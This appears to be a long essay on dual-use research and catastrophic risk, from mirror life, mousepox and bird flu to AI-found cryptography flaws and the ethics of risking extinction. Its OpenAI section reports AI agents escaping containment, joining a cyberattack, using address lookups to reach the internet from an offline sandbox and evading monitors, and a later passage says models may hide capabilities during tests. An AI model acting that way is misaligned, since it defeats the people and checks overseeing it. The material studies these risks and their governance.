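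Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. But Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror molecules, has argued that mirror life is a distant prospect and that broad limits could block valuable research. Much of the disagreement is over how close to a living cell research should be allowed to get. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror bacterium. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that countries still had no joint plan for the risk.

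So far the mirror-life researchers have given up a distant goal, which is easier than stopping an experiment that is ready to run. They will find restraint harder if someone comes within a year or two of success.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 after an accident. Thousands of AI agents had escaped in July, and hundreds of them had taken part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level on its own scale of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

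OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates the pause to late July. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in August, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training in which models used tools. It now required such monitoring for its stronger models and separated risky work more thoroughly from the internet. Staff who received an alert were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

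These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent was practising searches on what should have been an offline copy of the web. It discovered it could still reach the system that looks up internet addresses, and used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. This was trivial compared with a cyberattack, but it showed that OpenAI's safety argument had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then stopped all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

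OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. Before that, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own enclosures, and fixed several previously unknown flaws they found. It also blocked internet access for frontier training. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

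OpenAI deserves credit for pausing more broadly after the smaller incident than after the larger one, and for publishing the details. But it decided on its own when it was safe to restart, and Kennedy's complaint applies more strongly to it than to the biologists, who at least had to persuade rival laboratories and a public agency. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined part of OpenAI's monitoring that year and found ways for agents to avoid it, including one that could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither group had checked the fixes when Reuters reported this in October.

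The pauses at Asilomar and OpenAI were both about containment. OpenAI stopped to build better enclosures for its models, much as the scientists at Asilomar asked for better laboratories, but it did not ask whether anyone should build the next model. Of the three groups, only the mirror-life group concluded that what it was studying, mirror life, should not exist.

### Why could the biologists stop?

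The biologists of 1974 had several advantages, and AI companies share only some of them.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A small field, mostly on public grants | A few specialised groups | A few large companies, in rival countries |
| Cost of waiting | Some months of research | Little, for now | High |
| Evidence | Open, and any good laboratory could test it | Published, but nobody can safely test the organism | Mostly inside the companies |
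| Where to stop | Named kinds of experiment | A living mirror cell, with disputes about earlier steps | No agreed point |

Training the most capable AI models takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, so an agreement to halt that work would need fewer signatures than Berg's did. But those companies do not depend on a common funder. The NIH could threaten to withdraw a biologist's grant, but no single body pays for AI research in both the United States and China.

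The losses from waiting are a much larger obstacle. Biologists competed for discoveries and prizes in 1974, but the biotechnology industry barely existed. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. A moratorium a few years later would probably have met far more resistance. OpenAI said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a company holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents caution as losing a contest.

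AI companies could provide some of the shared evidence by letting outsiders inspect more of their systems and publicly reporting every escape, and OpenAI has moved in this direction. But they cannot easily accumulate evidence the way biologists did with recombinant DNA. Once biologists had shown that a laboratory strain of *E. coli* did badly in the gut, the result stayed true, and they could relax the rules permanently. A test showing that one AI model is safely contained is much weaker evidence about its successor, which may be better at finding a way out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges a similar difficulty, that new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. AI companies may therefore have to repeat the whole argument for each model, and the precautions may need to get stricter over time.

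An agreement also needs a stopping point that everyone can recognise. Berg's letter listed experiments, so a biologist could tell whether her next one was included. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. It suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text but did not say where the first limit should be.

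## How should a researcher decide what to study and publish?

Moratoriums are rare, so there is usually no public letter listing the experiments to avoid. A researcher has to decide what to study and publish by herself or with a few colleagues, while knowing little about who might later use her results.

A group of Australian scientists was in this position in 2001. They were trying to control periodic mouse plagues in parts of Australia by turning a mild mousepox virus into an infectious contraceptive. They accidentally created a strain that killed even mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox or vaccinated against it. The virus does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and a similar alteration might let smallpox overcome vaccination. The scientists published their result. Later that year, someone mailed anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people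 and killing five. According to *Dual-use decision making*, policymakers became aware of the wider problem that year.

The philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, use mousepox to explain what they call the dual-use dilemma, which a researcher faces when people could use the same research for good or for harm. The Australian mousepox researchers had a reason to go ahead, since a contraceptive might have controlled the mice, and a reason not to, since a terrorist might try the same thing with smallpox. They meant no harm, but they faced a dilemma because others might steal a dangerous strain or apply the published results to a worse virus. Governments face it too when they decide whether to fund or restrict the work.

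Some dangerous projects raise no dilemma. Miller and Selgelid think that developing biological weapons for use is wrong because these weapons of mass destruction inevitably kill civilians. They presume that other research should be allowed unless someone gives a reason to stop it, because knowledge is valuable both in itself and for its benefits, and nearly everyone accepts that freedom of inquiry is a good.

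### Four separate decisions

A researcher who notices a danger in her work has at least four decisions to make: whether to do the work, how to do it, whether to publish it, and whom to share it with.

When she decides whether to do the work, a list of warning signs helps. In 2004 the US National Research Council named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which include making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen more deadly and helping it to spread. An experiment on the list is not necessarily wrong, but a biologist who plans one should stop and estimate the danger. Miller and Selgelid suggest multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by the harm it would do. For misuse, the probability has two parts:

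expected harm = chance of a dangerous result × chance that someone misuses it × deaths if they do

Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a dangerous virus, someone would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it as a weapon, and an attack would kill ten million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths. If misuse is ten times as likely as the researcher thinks, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths. Biologists are the right people to estimate the chance of a dangerous result, but Miller and Selgelid point out that security experts know more about misuse, and public health experts know more about how many people would die. A biologist who estimates all three numbers alone is mostly guessing. Even experts should not trust the answer too much, because terrorists change their plans in response to what defenders do.

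Sometimes biologists want to create a dangerous microbe to prepare a defence against it. Miller and Selgelid would ask for evidence that the threat is real. If the microbe exists only in a scientist's imagination, they think creating it is unnecessary and too risky.

A researcher who decides to go ahead should then ask whether a safer approach could bring similar benefits, as *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* recommends. A virologist may be able to study one protein without growing the live virus, or use a strain too weak to make anyone ill. Researchers easily overlook this question because they have usually chosen their methods and grown attached to them by the time a committee asks about the danger.

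A researcher can publish a finding without publishing every detail. Miller and Selgelid suggest reporting it in a way that does not let most readers repeat the experiment, while giving a few people with security clearance enough detail to check it. They would rather look for options like this than weigh academic freedom against security, since a good one protects both. This approach would have helped little with the mousepox experiment, because the technique was already in standard textbooks. The new and dangerous information was that the alteration worked, and any honest report had to include that.

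Sharing results with only a few people can also make others suspicious. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that a secret American defence programme, Project Jefferson, had involved making vaccine-resistant anthrax. Its purpose was to reproduce research that Russian scientists had published openly. But a foreign government that learns of such a programme cannot easily tell whether it is meant for defence or attack.

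### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups of virologists, led from the Netherlands and the United States, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The groups wanted to find out whether it could evolve to do so, because knowing this might help health officials recognise dangerous changes early. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, write that experiments like these brought the dual-use problem into focus for biology.

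In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the flu experiments. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The board had chosen Miller and Selgelid's third option, which proved very hard to carry out. Nobody had a system for deciding which scientists and health officials should receive the missing details, or for keeping those details secret afterward. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and recommended publishing both papers, though it was divided over the Dutch one. Both appeared within three months.

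By the time the board gave its advice, the viruses already existed, and an accident could have released them even if the journals published nothing. People who thought that nobody should make such viruses needed to object years earlier, when the groups applied for their grants.

### What does due care require?

A researcher who has estimated the danger must still decide how much she personally must do about it. In *Taking Due Care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed criteria for this. Roughly, a life scientist has a duty to prevent a harm if she can reasonably foresee it, if preventing it is within her professional capacity, and if the burden is proportionate to the harm. They concluded that scientists cannot be expected to prevent bioterrorism in general, but can reasonably be asked to think about misuse, guard dangerous materials and report worrying activities.

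By these criteria, the mousepox group deserved little blame for starting its work. Miller and Selgelid think nobody could realistically have predicted that work on a contraceptive for mice would suggest how to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox. Two virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, disagreed, arguing that earlier studies had made the lethal strain predictable. But once the mice had died, anyone could foresee the danger, and the scientists could delay or shorten their paper with only a modest sacrifice. They then had a duty to think hard about publishing, though not necessarily a duty to keep quiet, because a warning could also help governments prepare.

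The bird flu groups could foresee the danger from the start, since they were trying to make the virus spread. They could also prevent harm, because they chose the strains and the methods. Only the burden of giving up the work is really open to argument. The groups would have lost years of research, and the public would have lost whatever protection the results might bring. The more protection someone expects, the more likely they are to say that a very secure laboratory was enough, rather than that the groups should have studied something else.

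Researchers are poor judges of their own burdens. Giving up a paper feels like an enormous loss to a doctoral student with two years of funding left, but it is a small sacrifice compared with even a slight chance of causing a pandemic. Universities could reduce this sacrifice by counting confidential work towards degrees and promotions.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people make mistakes, and the more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of those mistakes will do harm.

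Suppose several researchers independently make the same dangerous discovery. Releasing it would be harmful, but each of them has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and anyone who judges it safe will publish. One researcher keeps quiet with a probability of 0.9. Two both keep quiet with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and n researchers all keep quiet with a probability of 0.9^n. So the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

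chance of release = 1 − 0.9^n

This is 41% for five researchers and 88% for twenty, although every one of them is careful and means well.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The person who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm, and everyone else's caution makes no difference. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Stefan Schubert (2022) gives two examples, the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that one country might try to cool the climate by itself. Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret was open to the same problem.

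Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people in this situation from acting alone. Schubert lists several ways to follow it. The researchers can talk to each other before anyone acts, agree on a procedure for deciding as a group, or make it a norm to defer to what the others think or do. Deferring may not require a conversation. If a researcher realises that several colleagues must have the same result and that none has published it, she can take their silence as a sign that she has overlooked something.

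The choice of procedure matters a lot. The last column of this table shows the reverse case, in which the release would be safe and useful and each researcher has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

| Researchers | Harmful release happens if any one can publish | Harmful release happens if more than half must agree | Useful release fails if any one can veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
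| 5 | 41% | About 1% | 41% |
| 20 | 88% | Less than one in a million | 88% |

Giving everyone a veto therefore replaces one curse with another. A majority vote does much better, but the tiny numbers in the middle column hold only if the researchers make their mistakes independently. People in the same field read the same papers and compete for the same grants, so they may make the same mistakes. If all twenty would make the same mistake for the same reason, a vote among them is no safer than asking one of them, and they would do better to consult somebody from outside.

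Consulting others is also risky, since everyone the researcher consults learns the secret. It makes sense to begin with two or three people who can judge the danger, and to describe the kind of result before giving them any details.

A more basic objection is that the same reasoning can suppress valuable work. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. New ideas have often looked dangerous to most people who first heard them, and a scientist who always deferred to her colleagues would never publish anything that shocked them.

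This is a good objection to deferring as a general habit. It is weaker for catastrophic technologies, because people can correct a mistaken theory but cannot recall the recipe for a virus, or an AI model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Waiting usually keeps open the option of releasing them later. The objection is stronger for warnings than for releases. Robert Pollack did not wait for his colleagues to agree before he phoned Paul Berg in 1971, and if he had been wrong, he would only have delayed an experiment.

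### The case for openness

Scientists have reasons to publish besides advancing their careers. Oppenheimer thought that nobody could be a scientist without believing it is "of the highest value to share your knowledge", and that secrecy undermines the basic purpose of science (quoted in Satyanarayana, 2011, *Dual dual-use research of concern*). He had run a secret laboratory, so he knew what he was giving up when he accepted secrecy.

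Openness is partly a safety measure, because outsiders find errors that a small team has missed, and doctors and vaccine makers cannot prepare for a danger they have never heard of. Restricting details to people with clearance tends to favour scientists in rich countries. In 2012, Indonesian health officials were among those who most needed to know how H5N1 might change, because the virus had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. Limiting the details to people with American security clearance would have excluded them.

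Academic freedom also matters because an official who can suppress dangerous findings can suppress embarrassing ones too, and outsiders who have not seen a finding cannot tell why it was suppressed. But freedom of inquiry protects asking questions and reporting answers much more than it protects making dangerous things. For example, a chemist's freedom to write about explosives does not entitle him to store them in a block of flats.

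These arguments make openness the right policy for nearly all research. They also mean that a researcher who withholds a result should be able to say what harm she fears, who could cause it, and when she expects to publish.

### The American rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies that fund research to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or killing more often. The agencies paused about 40 projects. A permanent policy, which took until July 2026, in practice bans the government from paying for such research. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the federal government's first "explicit prohibition" on the research, according to *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026).

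*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes new US rules on research with high-risk pathogens. The government will no longer fund seven categories of work, including research that could make pathogens spread more easily or evade the immune system, and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. It also will not fund work on mirror life. The policy seems to cover every pathogen, whereas earlier rules concentrated on particular ones. Before applying for a grant, researchers and universities must identify work that could cause serious harm and weigh its risks and benefits. An independent board then reviews any project that might be forbidden, which the funding agencies used to do themselves. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose existing grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for five years.

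Under this policy, the bird flu groups would presumably not get federal money for their experiments. The policy doesn't cover privately funded research, and the government would need a new law from Congress to change that.

Some critics of the policy wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for tighter control of this research, said the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it was intended to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. About half of the paused projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd disease to single out if the aim is to prevent a sudden pandemic.

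The independent board is a clear improvement, because an agency that has chosen to support a project has a reason to find it safe. But the vague wording is a serious fault. Huxiu reports that researchers may be unable to tell in advance whether an experiment breaks the new rules, whereas they could with Berg's letter of 1974. Cautious biologists will then avoid harmless work, while bolder ones will decide that the rules do not apply to them. The policy gave the agencies 120 days, until about the end of November, to produce detailed guidance, and much depends on how precise it is.

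### Should AI companies look for weaknesses in encryption?

In 2026 AI companies faced a dual-use dilemma about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages and bank payments private. Knowing about a weakness in one of these methods helps defenders see what to replace, but it also helps attackers see what to attack. Breaking these methods would probably not kill millions of people by itself, so this is not a clear case of a catastrophic technology. But the companies had to make the same four decisions, with very few rules to help them.

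At first, Anthropic published what it found. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better. The world was already moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and public attacks would help show which methods deserved confidence.

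The companies treated later findings differently. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and the official post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They had also decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards so that their models, including those they use internally, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

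They did not mention a pause, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, had reportedly asked for one. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some officials feared China might steal the work. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering further restrictions, such as requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography and giving the agency a first look at any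 significant finding.

Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's right to make these decisions, calling codebreaking a "huge national security issue". A sensible argument for a short pause is that nobody can steal a discovery before it is made, and the delay gives people time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027.

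Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop an adversary from making them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

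Her argument is stronger for cryptography than for virology, because a flaw in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and a rival may find it first, while a dangerous new virus may never exist if virologists decline to make it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a long pause could use up most of the time defenders have gained.

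Letting the NSA see findings first is also different from telling the people who can repair the systems. The agency gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that goes unrepaired. In this case it acted well, issuing a public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. Goldwasser's position would still allow Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their methods secret while people replace the vulnerable systems, but the companies have not said when they will publish those methods.

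## May anyone risk everyone's life for a great benefit?

A researcher or company that has taken every reasonable precaution can still leave other people in some danger. Whether they are morally permitted to go ahead depends on what makes it wrong to endanger people, which philosophers have found hard to explain.

### What is wrong with exposing people to risk?

The simplest answer is that a risk is exactly as bad as its expected harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that this rule forbids some caution that seems reasonable. Suppose an engineer must choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The rule requires the second option, because 0.0005 expected deaths are fewer than 0.001, and the engineer may not give extra weight to avoiding a disaster. Under the same rule, it is better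 to expose one person to a 90% chance of death than a hundred people to a 1% chance each, which seems unfair to the one.

A strict right not to be exposed to any chance of death would stop all traffic, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises its residents' risk of death. An exception for small risks would help, but the philosopher Robert Nozick saw that any limit looks arbitrary to people who think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

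Hansson suggests that people have a right not to face risks that others create, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A driver may endanger his neighbours because they may drive too, and all of them are better off with cars. Frontier AI fits this pattern badly because a farmer in Peru cannot expose engineers in San Francisco to a comparable risk in return. The arrangement could therefore be fair to her only if she received a good share of the benefits.

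### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) begins with a much smaller gamble. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The annoyed driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nearly anyone would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether OpenAI should release its next model, GPT-5.

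Häggström sees three differences between the cases, and he thinks each makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for an AI model. AI might also do far more good or end far more lives. Finally, the driver asked his passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

He is right about the failure to ask. The unknown odds also call for caution, although the true risk could be lower or higher than people fear. The larger stakes are a weaker argument, because the possible benefit has grown along with the possible harm. People accept dangerous operations to gain years of life, though they wouldn't risk a life to save five minutes, and the builders of AI think their offer is more like the operation.

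Häggström judges the current risk of extinction from AI to be well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may disagree, but he thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he thinks their tests cannot show this. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. The model may also already be dangerous when the company runs it in-house to test it. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though its 2023 report on the model said that the risks needed further research. The report also said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources. The physicists had written in similar terms about setting fire to the air.

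*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the builders for a different reason. It argues that nobody has established that general intelligence is good for a species in the long run, so people who want to create more of it should show that they can manage the dangers.

Drug companies already carry a burden like this, even though people die when a good drug is delayed. But no company can prove that a drug or an AI model is risk-free, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

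OpenAI released GPT-5, and humanity survived. This is some evidence that the risk was low, but it does not show that the decision was right. Hansson gives the example of someone who sends a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. That decision is bad even if the bridge holds.

### How small is small enough?

Häggström would not object to a risk of 1 in 10^30, because crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. One in a million is harder to dismiss:

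8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he does not treat the sum as decisive. It multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, and philosophers have argued since Pascal's wager about whether to act on such sums. Including everyone who might live in the future, 10^16 people on one cautious estimate, would raise the sum to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström leaves future people out because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

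The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%.

Häggström describes the parameter a little differently, as the level of extinction risk below which AI development need not stop. Other readers mistook it for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and then gave his probability that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, which also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going on with extreme caution. The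 distinction between the two figures matters because someone who would accept at most a 2% risk, but believes the real risk is 20%, ought to want AI development to stop.

A limit of 2% also means very little until someone says what it covers. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take another with GPT-6, and his rivals may do the same with their own models. The chance that at least one of n releases kills everyone is then:

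total risk = 1 − 0.98^n

If each release carries a 2% risk, the total risk is 18% after 10 releases and 51% after 35. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700, and rival companies would have to agree on how to divide the 2% among themselves.

The calculation assumes that each release adds a separate 2% risk. If the danger depends mostly on one fact, such as whether present training methods can make any powerful AI obedient, then surviving ten releases is a reason to fear the eleventh less. But the eleventh model will also be more capable than the first ten, so their record is only a rough guide. A sensible limit has to cover the whole series. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does this by adding up the danger over the course of development and setting a ceiling on the total.

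### Who could agree to the risk?

A surgeon who operates without the patient's informed consent does wrong even if the operation was a good idea. The same rule works badly outside medicine. If AI companies needed consent from everyone a project affects, one person could stop it. Hansson notes that under such a rule any resident could forbid anyone else to drive in her town, and citizens would block each other in "a society of stalemates". If the majority decides instead, Hansson would not call the result informed consent, because people who disagree cannot opt out.

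Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. This would require democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. More recently, in *Full speed ahead!*, he asked for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

No institution can hold a worldwide vote, and an American election would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Even in a worldwide vote, children could not take part, and it is doubtful that 51% of adults have the right to expose the other 49% to a serious chance of death because they find the odds acceptable. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate than a company board's approval would, but it could still wrong the people who were outvoted.

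Companies cannot currently claim even this weaker kind of consent. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until someone has shown it is safe and controllable. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise a worldwide discussion, using their own models to draft rules that most people could accept. It admits that the result would have limited legitimacy, because the participants might not be representative. The companies would also be asking people whether the companies themselves may proceed, so somebody else would need to choose the questions.

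### Surgery for a fatal condition

The best argument for going ahead starts from the deaths that will happen anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine advances a great deal. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The argument surprised many readers because Bostrom had done as much as anyone to make human extinction a serious subject in philosophy.

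He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence worked as intended and cured ageing, they might die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Building it now then raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

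Bostrom does not recommend launching at a risk of 97%, because safety research may reduce the danger if people wait. Waiting also costs lives, so he looks for the delay that gives people the most years on average. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. The model gives these delays:

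| Risk if launched today | Best delay if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Best delay if research cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In the model, the highest acceptable risk is 19% when AI safety research is slow but only about 3% when it is fast, because waiting achieves so little when research is slow.

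In more detailed versions, Bostrom allows for people who dislike gambling with the life they have, which lengthens the delay. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before using the system widely.

He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, because it might push the work into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or might never end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that the systems a company already has remain dangerous while it waits, so a pause in which safety research makes no progress only prolongs the exposure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban that might last for decades. It accepts that the ban would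 mean forgoing real benefits and would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but argues that the present course creates a greater risk of such rule.

The blogger Nicholas Decker goes further than Bostrom in his 2026 essay *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that extinction is nothing special because it only rearranges deaths that were already going to happen. This argument proves too much, since a murderer could say the same about his victim. Decker replies in effect that the dead cannot mind being dead, but that is also true of murder victims. Bostrom avoids the problem by counting the years of life people would lose.

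Decker is more persuasive when he says that everyone imposes risks on others, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu. He thinks that anyone who argues about which risks are too large has accepted that only consequences matter. Hansson concedes part of this, since he doubts that a theory of duties can set a limit without considering probabilities and benefits. But under his own test, it also matters who receives the benefits and whether others may impose similar risks in return. Driving passes that test much more easily than building superintelligence does.

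### Eight billion patients

A heart patient decides about his own operation, but the decision in Bostrom's model affects eight billion people, who should want to launch at different times. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% a year. If one puts individual life expectancies into his formula, a person with five years left should want to launch once the risk falls to 65%, whereas a person with seventy years left should want to wait until it falls to 11%.

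Bostrom discusses this conflict and sides with the worse off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them priority would bring the launch forward. This is a serious argument, because most of the people who would die during a long delay are not the comfortable people who ask for it. But it does not justify making a healthy ten-year-old share the risk of the launch.

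Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent and counts only people's own lives, although many people also care about future generations. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left out important factors, including the effect on humanity's long-term survival, and in the paper he denies that it supports any particular policy. Häggström finds this too convenient, since policymakers may act on the paper anyway.

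The two sides also disagree about what people want. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, while Häggström expects the average person to find the question absurd. Neither cites a survey that asked people about this choice. If Decker is confident that people would accept the risk, he has little reason to oppose asking them first.

### Rights, welfare and the world without AI

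Even people who care only about expected welfare can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that the extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If its value falls quickly, enormous wealth is only a little better than ordinary comfort, so almost no risk is worth taking. A slower decline would justify much more risk.

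If the aim is instead to keep humanity going, the danger of doing without AI matters most. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats give humanity a 10% chance of extinction this century, and a safe superintelligence would remove that risk. Building superintelligence with a 5% risk of extinction would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%, while building it with a 15% risk would lower it to 85%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily this kind of reasoning could make a risk of a few per cent rational for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to live longer should accept a higher risk, which is worrying if they are the ones deciding.

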